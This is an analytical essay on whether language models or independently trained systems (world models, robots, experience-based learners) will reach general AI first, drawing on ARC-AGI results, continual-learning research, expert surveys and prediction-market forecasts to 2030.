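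Sutton left a company run by the game developer John Carmack to start Oak Lab (Constantin, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*, 2026). His cofounder is a former student, Khurram Javed. In Sequoia Capital's podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026), they described their long-term target as a mind with a trillion parameters that never stops learning and runs on 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain uses. Javed admits that this is impossible with today's memory chips.

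Sutton and Javed are skeptical of training AI in simulators that people build. They think the real world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so a simulator will always leave out something that matters. Javed says an agent should learn its own simulator from experience and correct it when it is wrong. If they are right, Ineffable's system could master its artificial world and still struggle outside it, as AlphaZero would.

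Sutton overlooks MuZero and V-JEPA 2 when he says the field has practically no systems that learn a model of the world and then plan with it. Javed's version of the claim is easier to defend, because he means planning with abstractions that the system discovered for itself, such as "take a plane to another city," rather than predicting the next second. NeurIPS's *The Oak Architecture* outlines Sutton's design for doing this, in which an agent picks out features of its experience, sets itself the task of reaching them, learns how, and then plans with those skills. Neither founder describes a working system of this kind.

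### Byrnes and the brain's learning algorithm

Byrnes argues for a different kind of AI from the fact that the human brain exists. His reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. The brain is a general intelligence, and people invented language, mathematics and science without an earlier civilization's text to copy.
2. It learns from far less data than a language model.
3. It keeps learning throughout life.
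4. No current AI method can do all this, so the brain must use a learning algorithm that nobody has found yet.
5. Someone will find an algorithm like it, and systems that use it will overtake language models.

The second premise holds for words. A child hears at most about 100 million words by about age 12, and 30 trillion tokens is more than 200,000 times as many. Evolution is unlikely to have done most of the brain's learning in advance, because the human genome holds only about 750 megabytes, and most of that has nothing to do with how the brain learns. It could not contain much knowledge of chemistry or programming. Byrnes thinks evolution mainly supplied a learning algorithm, along with innate drives such as hunger and curiosity that serve as its rewards.

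The argument gives good reason to think that a route without internet text exists, but much less basis for predicting when anyone will find it. Neuroscientists have studied the brain for more than a century without extracting an algorithm that learns as people do. The fifth premise also doesn't specify who will find the route, so it could be language models working as AI researchers.

### Learning after training

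Byrnes's third premise is also the most common complaint about language models. A company trains a model, fixes its parameters and gives every user the same network. Those parameters stay the same however much text about a user's business the model processes. Sutton told Patel that people become useful in a job by learning about their particular part of the world, which nobody could have taught them in advance.

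Developers can't simply leave training switched on, because a network updated on one new example at a time tends to forget things it learned before. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Sutton sees it as a sign of a deeper weakness, which is that training makes a network solve the problems it has seen but doesn't ensure that what it learns from one situation will improve its behavior in others.

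Networks can also gradually lose the ability to learn. For a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues trained networks to distinguish one pair of image categories after another. In one version of the experiment, accuracy fell from 89 percent on an early pair to 77 percent on the 2,000th. Their remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps replacing a few little-used units with new random ones, so the network always has fresh units to learn with.

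To prevent forgetting, Oak Lab also wants to give every parameter its own learning speed:

*wᵢ ← wᵢ − αᵢ ∂L/∂wᵢ*,

where *L* is the error on the new example. Most of the speeds, *αᵢ*, would be tiny, so a new example would change only the relevant parts of the network. Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable." But according to NUS, the National University of Singapore, he also told an audience there that most existing reinforcement learning algorithms cannot learn continually. His own tradition therefore has much the same problem as language models.

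A related idea has worked on a small scale in a language model. In October 2025, Jessy Lin and colleagues taught a model new facts and then tested it on older ones. After ordinary training, its score on the older facts fell by 89 percent. When they changed only the memory slots most specific to the new facts, the score fell by 11 percent.

Javed says that Cursor, which makes programming software, already retrains its models on data from large numbers of users. He considers this an inefficient kind of continual learning, because a user who wants to teach the model something personal has to compete with everyone else.

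Javed said "we can do as much pre-training as we want," as long as the model keeps learning afterwards. He thinks developers would have to train a new model from scratch with Oak Lab's methods, because a model's learning speeds must develop along with its knowledge. That new model could still start with text, so if continual learning arrives, it may improve language models instead of replacing them.

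A model can also learn without changing its parameters, by using its context, the text and other input it is currently working with. Silver and Sutton themselves count this as a form of reinforcement learning. Learning this way is fast and causes no forgetting in the network, but the context has limited room. Notes in a file can carry information from one session to the next, though they may not capture a skill. Javed describes people who lose the sense of where their limbs are and can no longer walk. They relearn it over two or three years by watching their feet, and it is hard to imagine them doing so from a page of instructions.

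### Chollet's definition and the ARC-AGI results

François Chollet's 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* makes learning speed the definition of intelligence. In simplified form,

*intelligence = average over many tasks of (difficulty of generalization)/(prior knowledge + experience)*.

By this definition, a program that learns chess from 100,000 games is more intelligent than one that needs 44 million to play equally well. Skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence, because a developer can produce it with enough data.

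Chollet's ARC-AGI tests are meant to measure this. The first two versions consist of colored-grid puzzles in which the system has to infer a rule from a few examples and apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games without instructions, so the player has to find out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. When it appeared earlier in 2026, every leading model scored below 1 percent, according to R&D World, although people could solve all the games.

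By November the best models had almost perfect scores, as ARC Prize's *Results* shows.

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.09% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.72% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.81% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.55% |
| Muse Spark Open | 89.0% | 57.5% | 0.42% |

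The lower half of the table shows that a model can be good at the puzzles and still fail at the games, so learning by acting seems to be a separate ability. Models trained on text can acquire it, as the upper half shows.

Memory greatly affected Astra's score. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7 percent when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9 percent when software preserved its internal reasoning between requests. R&D World reports that in one run with such software, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of the levels it completed. Some apparent inability to learn may therefore be a fault in the software around the model.

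These results show that a language model can learn an unfamiliar task quickly. They don't settle how intelligent the models are by Chollet's definition, because the denominator includes everything a model learned beforehand, from trillions of tokens of text and perhaps from practice on similar games. The games also take only minutes, so they test memory less than a job that takes months would.

Systems without a language model have made less progress on these tests. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) describes AlexNot, a program that uses no neural network and searches for a short rule to explain the examples. It solved 13.33 percent of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for $0.000035 each. That low cost is much closer to what Chollet means by efficiency, but AlexNot relies on ideas about shapes and patterns that its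 designers built in.

### Experience on top of text

Reinforcement learning currently produces its broadest results when it starts from a language model. Suppose a correct answer is 20 tokens long and the vocabulary contains 100,000 tokens. A network that writes at random has one chance in 100,000²⁰, or 10¹⁰⁰, of producing it, so it will never receive a reward. A pretrained model answers correctly often enough to learn from the rewards it receives.

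In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek used this approach for a model called R1-Zero, applying reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained language model without an intermediate stage of training on worked solutions. The model's score on a mathematics competition for American high school students rose from 15.6 to 71 percent. Silver and Sutton rightly cite this work as a success for learning from experience, but DeepSeek had first trained the model on nearly 15 trillion tokens of text.

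Later that year, Yang Yue and colleagues found evidence that reinforcement learning adds less than such scores suggest. Trained models did better than the original models when each had one attempt at a problem. With hundreds of attempts, the original models often solved more problems, which suggests that training had mainly made good answers more frequent. The new mathematics of 2026 makes a permanent limit unlikely, but the finding fits the view that experience builds on what text provides.

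Sutton expects this arrangement to be temporary. In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, he argued that AI methods that rely on human knowledge do well at first and then lose to general methods that make better use of growing computing power. He told Patel that nothing in principle prevents developers from starting with human knowledge, but that in practice they become attached to it. His best example is Go, where the original AlphaGo learned from human games before it practiced against itself. Less than two years after AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol, AlphaZero played better without using human games.

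If other fields follow the pattern of Go, where AlphaGo Zero surpassed AlphaGo without learning from human games, then systems trained without human data will surpass language models. The comparison depends on whether a system starting from scratch in those fields can get useful feedback, as it can in Go. A robot learning to walk can be scored on how long it stays upright, but a system learning to write contracts would begin with random strings of words, and there would be no useful way to rank them as contracts.

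### A result that would show independence

To show that learning from experience is enough, a system would have to become broadly capable, not just master another game, without learning from human text, human demonstrations or a language model's answers. Patel cited the philosopher Toby Ord's observation that DeepMind's method trained a separate specialist for each game. Sutton replied that the idea is general and that nobody had tried to build one agent for all the games. A single network that learned hundreds of different tasks, and learned each new one faster than the last, would be good evidence that the idea is general.

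ARC-AGI-3 could provide an early sign. If a network trained only on other games, without any text, matched GPT-6.2 on this benchmark, that would show that experience can teach a system to learn quickly.

A harder test would be whether a system that learned from experience could read about 100 million words, as many as a child hears, and then learn chemistry from a textbook or a job from a few weeks of instruction. A language model trained on the same 100 million words can't do either today. If the system succeeded, most of its ability would have come from experience, with text supplying only the facts.

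The developers would also have to disclose who or what built the system's training environment. Language models now write most of the leading companies' code, and they could easily produce thousands of simulated tasks and the rewards for them. A system trained on these tasks might never read any text, but what it learned would still depend on the tasks and rewards a language model had written.

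## What is expected by 2030

The forecast is that no system trained on video or in robots, independently of language models, will be generally intelligent by 2030. Forecasters need to agree in advance on what would refute this, because a language model can shape even a system that never reads any text.

### A test for an independent system

Taking "by 2030" to mean by the end of that year, a system would refute the statement if it met four conditions:

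1. Outsiders have tested a working version by December 31, 2030. A company's plan or an edited demonstration is not enough.
2. One trained system can do most of the cognitive work that people do, including work its developers did not prepare it for. It has to meet the same standard that people apply to language models.
3. Its general ability came from video, from robots or from its own experience. It may read, since an AGI has to, but only about as much as a well-read adult, which is a few hundred million words.
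4. No language model taught it. Its parameters started from random values, and its training did not include a language model's answers, captions, tasks or rewards.

The limit in the third condition is arbitrary, but small changes to it hardly matter because it is about 100,000 times less text than a leading language model trains on. The limit would exclude a robot whose vision encoder was trained on billions of captions. The fourth condition allows a language model to write ordinary training software, or even invent the system's design, because neither would teach the system any law or chemistry.

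Two easier events could happen by 2030 without refuting the statement. One is a useful home robot. Epoch AI's *Where autonomy works* (2026) reports that commercial robots still can't do most household tasks, although robots that deliver food or move goods around warehouses are already in regular use. On Metaculus, a site that combines its users' predictions, 112 people gave a 74 percent chance that a robot able to learn new tasks from video will sell for under $20,000 before 2030 (*Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot…*). In another Metaculus question, *How many units of humanoid robots will be cumulatively sold globally* (2024), 23 forecasters estimated that about 3.5 million humanoid robots will be sold for housework before 2031. These forecasts fit with Levine's hope for a robot housekeeper by about 2030. But such a robot wouldn't refute the statement if it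 ran on a language model, and so wasn't independent, or if it could only do housework, and so wasn't general.

The other event is the arrival of a multimodal AGI with a language model at its core. A successor to GPT-6 Astra might watch video, hold a conversation and control a robot as well as a person could. The date statement would still be true, because the system's breadth would have come from a network first trained on text. Many people would nevertheless take the system as proof that AI had needed vision and a body.

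### What the AAAI survey asked

The survey that skeptics cite most often is from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. In it, 76 percent of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI (AAAI, 2025). Of the 475 respondents, 67 percent were academics and 19 percent worked for companies, according to *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*.

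The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* mentions only language models in its headline, but the survey question was about "current AI approaches", which also include video prediction, robot learning and reinforcement learning. Respondents who thought every existing method was inadequate would have given the same answer as those who objected only to language models.

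AAAI's question was also about scaling, meaning more data and computing power for existing methods. Someone can think scaling is not enough and still expect AGI to be a language model with something added. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind holds roughly this view. He thinks AGI may need one or two more breakthroughs, but he expects large foundation models to be a key component of the final system and has denied that language models are "a dead end," according to Manifold's *Are Transformers “the last technology to do all of ML” (before AGI)?*. He could have answered "unlikely" to AAAI's question while expecting AGI within three years.

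The survey is also dated, since it came before the proofs of 2026 and the near-perfect scores on ARC-AGI-3. The Decoder lists several gaps from the report, including long-term planning, continual learning, lasting memory and an understanding of cause and effect. Models have since improved a great deal at long tasks, but they still don't keep learning after training as people do.

AAAI also asked about embodiment, but only 31 percent of respondents chose to answer those questions, and they were probably more interested in robots than the rest. Three-quarters of them agreed that embodiment is important for the future of AI research. Asked whether such research needs robots or can use simulated worlds, 52 percent called robots useful and only 20 percent called them essential. The AAAI chapter describes embodiment as sufficient for learning causal models but "not strictly necessary."

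### When forecasters expect AGI

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events). Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers from April 20 to May 11. For this survey, AGI meant a commercial system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the job's economically useful non-physical tasks. It also had to cost no more than five times as much as human labor.

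The institute asked how likely it is that more than half the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and in which year this will happen if it does. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance. Assuming it happens, the median year was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039. Multiplying the two median probabilities gives roughly a 20 percent chance by 2039, so the chance by 2030 must be lower. Superforecasters also gave 80 percent, with a median year of 2047.

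Leaders at Google DeepMind expect AGI much sooner. On November 25, 2026, its co-founder Shane Legg put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at more than 50 percent, with a provisional estimate of 65 percent, according to Digg. Legg uses the term for a system that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. That is a much lower standard than outperforming most professionals in every occupation, so the two forecasts disagree less than their dates suggest.

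Hassabis's standard for AGI is higher than Legg's. Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, reports that he means AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities. In October he said it was two to three years away, which would be late 2028 to late 2029. According to *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”* (2026), Hassabis thought in April that AGI was very likely within five years and named computing power as the biggest bottleneck, and in June he said three to five years. The latest date in his range moved about 18 months earlier between April and October.

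In June Hassabis also said in *让AI像爱因斯坦？* (2026) that a long context is not enough for an agent that works over long periods. Such an agent still needs memory, a way to consolidate what it has learned, and the ability to learn without forgetting. He added that the next challenge for AI is to pose good questions as well as answer them. None of this requires a body or more video, and developers could try to add all of it to a language model.

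Past forecasts give some reason to take the earlier dates seriously. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters underestimated it most, experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* also notes that its panelists have underestimated progress on benchmarks. In the 2026 survey, for example, the median expert predicted that by the end of the year, the best model would succeed 80 percent of the time on software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

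Todd's rule of thumb is that what company leaders expected in six months took six to 18 months. If that ratio applied to Hassabis's estimate of two to three years, AGI would arrive between late 2028 and late 2035. But the rule comes from short forecasts, mostly about abilities that developers were already improving, and it might not hold for breakthroughs that nobody has made yet.

### Forecasts about architecture and robots

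Neither the panel's AGI question nor Legg's and Hassabis's forecasts specify what kind of system the AGI will be. Some prediction markets have questions about this, but none of those below matches the date statement.

Manifold, where people bet with play money, asked whether transformers will be the last major technology needed before AGI. In May 2026 its nine traders gave these probabilities:

| Answer | Probability |
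|---|---|
| Yes, transformers are enough | 7% |
| No, but breakthroughs will build on transformers | 50% |
| No, another kind of large foundation model | 5% |
| No, a paradigm shift is needed, such as JEPA | 38% |

V-JEPA 2 consists of transformers, so the "transformers" and "JEPA" answers overlap. If a system like it became the first AGI, traders could reasonably argue for either answer.

Manifold's *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?* has the same limitation, because its 51 percent probability covers both language models and transformers trained on video. A better question would still benefit from its rule that, if the AGI combines several models, the one that does most of the reasoning and planning decides the answer. In Manifold's *Will the first robotic AGI be developed using a transformer-like architecture?*, eight traders put the chance at 31 percent.

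A larger group answered Barnett's broader question on Metaculus, *Will the first AGI be based on deep learning?* In October 2024, 267 forecasters put the chance at 95 percent. Deep learning means training neural networks with many layers, so GPT-6 Astra, V-JEPA 2 and Helix 2.5 would all count as deep learning.

In 2025, members of the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, LEAP, read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress, each covering robots as well as software. They forecast "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each description at the end of 2030, as quoted in the forum post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's…* (2025). The post objects that even the slow scenario describes something close to AGI, so people who expected less had no suitable answer.

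According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the average expert expected 23 percent of panelists to choose rapid progress. This doesn't mean experts gave rapid progress a 23 percent chance, since a forecaster who was certain that 23 percent of the panel would choose it would give the same answer as one who saw a 23 percent chance that everybody would. The answers also combine expectations about robots and software, because each scenario includes both.

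### An illustrative set of probabilities

There is no forecast for the date statement, but an invented example can show how much the five statements differ. Suppose someone gives the text route a 50 percent chance of reaching AGI by the end of 2030 and an independent system a 5 percent chance. For simplicity, the illustrative numbers below leave out systems that fit neither description, such as a network whose breadth comes equally from text and video.

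| Outcome | Illustrative probability |
|---|---|
| Only the text route reaches AGI by the end of 2030 | 46% |
| Both do, the text route first | 3% |
| Both do, the independent system first | 1% |
| Only an independent system does | 1% |
| Neither does, and the text route gets there first later | 24% |
| Neither does, and an independent system gets there first later | 15% |
| Nobody ever builds an AGI | 10% |

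The probability that no independent system arrives by 2030 (the date statement) is 95 percent, because one arrives by then in only three of the outcomes, which total 5 percent. The probability that the text route reaches AGI first (priority) is 46 + 3 + 24 = 73 percent. The probability that the text route can reach AGI at all (sufficiency) must be higher, since it could do so without being first. It does reach AGI in outcomes that total 74 percent. If it could also have done so in half of the remaining 26 percent, the probability of sufficiency is 87 percent.

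The table doesn't determine exclusivity or form, because a kind of system might be possible even if nobody builds it. Since people are generally intelligent without having learned from text, this forecaster might give exclusivity 3 percent. Form implies exclusivity, so the forecaster can't consistently give form a higher probability, and might give it 2 percent. The forecaster can therefore be 95 percent sure of the date statement and 98 percent sure that an AGI need not be a language model.

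In this example, more than half of the date statement's 95 percent comes from outcomes in which nobody builds AGI by 2030, so the absence of an independent AGI at the end of 2030 will, on its own, be weak evidence for the text route. The date of the first AGI would be stronger evidence. The chance that it came from the text route is 96 percent (49 of 51) if it arrives by 2030 but 62 percent (24 of 39) if it arrives later, because a long delay would suggest a problem with the leading approach.

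### How success with text affects its rivals

The example also assumes that success on the text route would help independent systems succeed. It gives an independent system an 8 percent chance of reaching AGI by 2030 if the text route does (4 of 50), and a 2 percent chance if it doesn't (1 of 50). Someone else could reverse these figures and still give independent systems a 5 percent chance overall.

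If the text route leads to AGI, other approaches may get less support, because success draws money, chips and researchers to whatever succeeded. OpenAI's decisions to close Sora and disband its robotics team are early examples. A company with a working AGI would have even less reason to spend billions on training a different network on video. If the text route fails, some of the money spent on it would be freed, and investors might move it to world models or leave AI altogether.

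Automated research could have the opposite effect. A text-trained system that could do an AI researcher's whole job could test thousands of unfamiliar designs, including those that people had considered too risky to try. *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026) lists four pathways from AGI to superintelligence: further scaling, technological paradigm shifts, recursive self-improvement, and better coordination between agents. Recursive self-improvement could bring about a paradigm shift.

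How much this matters by 2030 depends on when the text route produces automated researchers. If they arrive in early 2028, they would have almost three years to design and train an independent system by the end of 2030. If they arrive in mid-2030, they would have six months. They would also have little reason to keep a new system independent, because a language model could teach it law and chemistry faster than it could learn them from scratch. Automated research is therefore more likely to refute the form statement, by producing an AGI that is not a language model, than to refute the date statement.

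### Observations before 2030

The claim that language models are enough would gain the most support from success at work that software can't grade. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) interviewed experts, most of whom thought that scaling language models would be enough. AISI's *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems* suggests looking for models that win competitions with human judges, such as essay prizes, and for models that learn on the job. The experts also said that models lacked original scientific insight, but this criticism mostly no longer applies in mathematics. Hassabis has proposed a harder test, in which developers would train a system only on what people knew by 1911 and see whether it could work out general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Most surviving knowledge from that time is written, so success would be impressive evidence of what text can teach.

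A lasting plateau would be evidence against the view that text is enough. AISI cites METR's finding that the length of software tasks models can complete doubles about every seven months. At that rate, starting from the 12 hours METR measured in early 2026, models would complete tasks that take a working month (about 167 hours) after log₂(167/12) ≈ 3.8 doublings, or around the middle of 2028. If they were well short of that at the end of 2030, despite much more computing and new kinds of memory, the text route would probably have reached a limit. A plateau only on work that isn't graded, such as negotiation, would suggest a narrower problem with feedback.

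The first system to reach AGI will settle whether language models have priority, as long as people have fixed the standard beforehand. Otherwise, Brockman and LeCun could disagree in 2029 about whether the same machine counts as AGI. Until then, the best evidence would be the performance gap between language models and independent systems on tasks that are new to both. If an independent system learned an unfamiliar office job faster than the best language model, that would count against the priority of language models, even if the independent system knew far less at the start.

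A single AGI built independently of language models would disprove the claim that they are the only path, but no observation before 2030 could prove it. The strongest evidence for the claim would be a serious attempt at an alternative that failed. For example, the claim would become more plausible if a company trained a JEPA on varied video with 10²⁶ operations, the upper limit of training compute for most 2026 Claude models, and it still could not learn to read a textbook. The failure of a much smaller model would be weak evidence.

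The form statement could prove false even if every independent project failed. One sign would be a leading company replacing its language model with a system that doesn't start by learning to predict text. If companies keep using text pretraining, that would only weakly support the statement, since they also keep methods because they are familiar and already work.

For the date statement, an early warning would be a network that matched the best language models on ARC-AGI-3 after training only on other games. Suppose this has a 50 percent chance of happening by the end of 2028 if an independent AGI is coming by 2030, and a 5 percent chance if not. Starting from the illustrative 5 percent, the probability of an independent AGI by 2030 becomes

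*(0.05 × 0.5)/(0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.05) ≈ 34 percent*.

If no network does this, the probability falls to about 3 percent. Success would raise the probability less if the developers had built in ideas suited to these games, and more if the same network could also learn to read.
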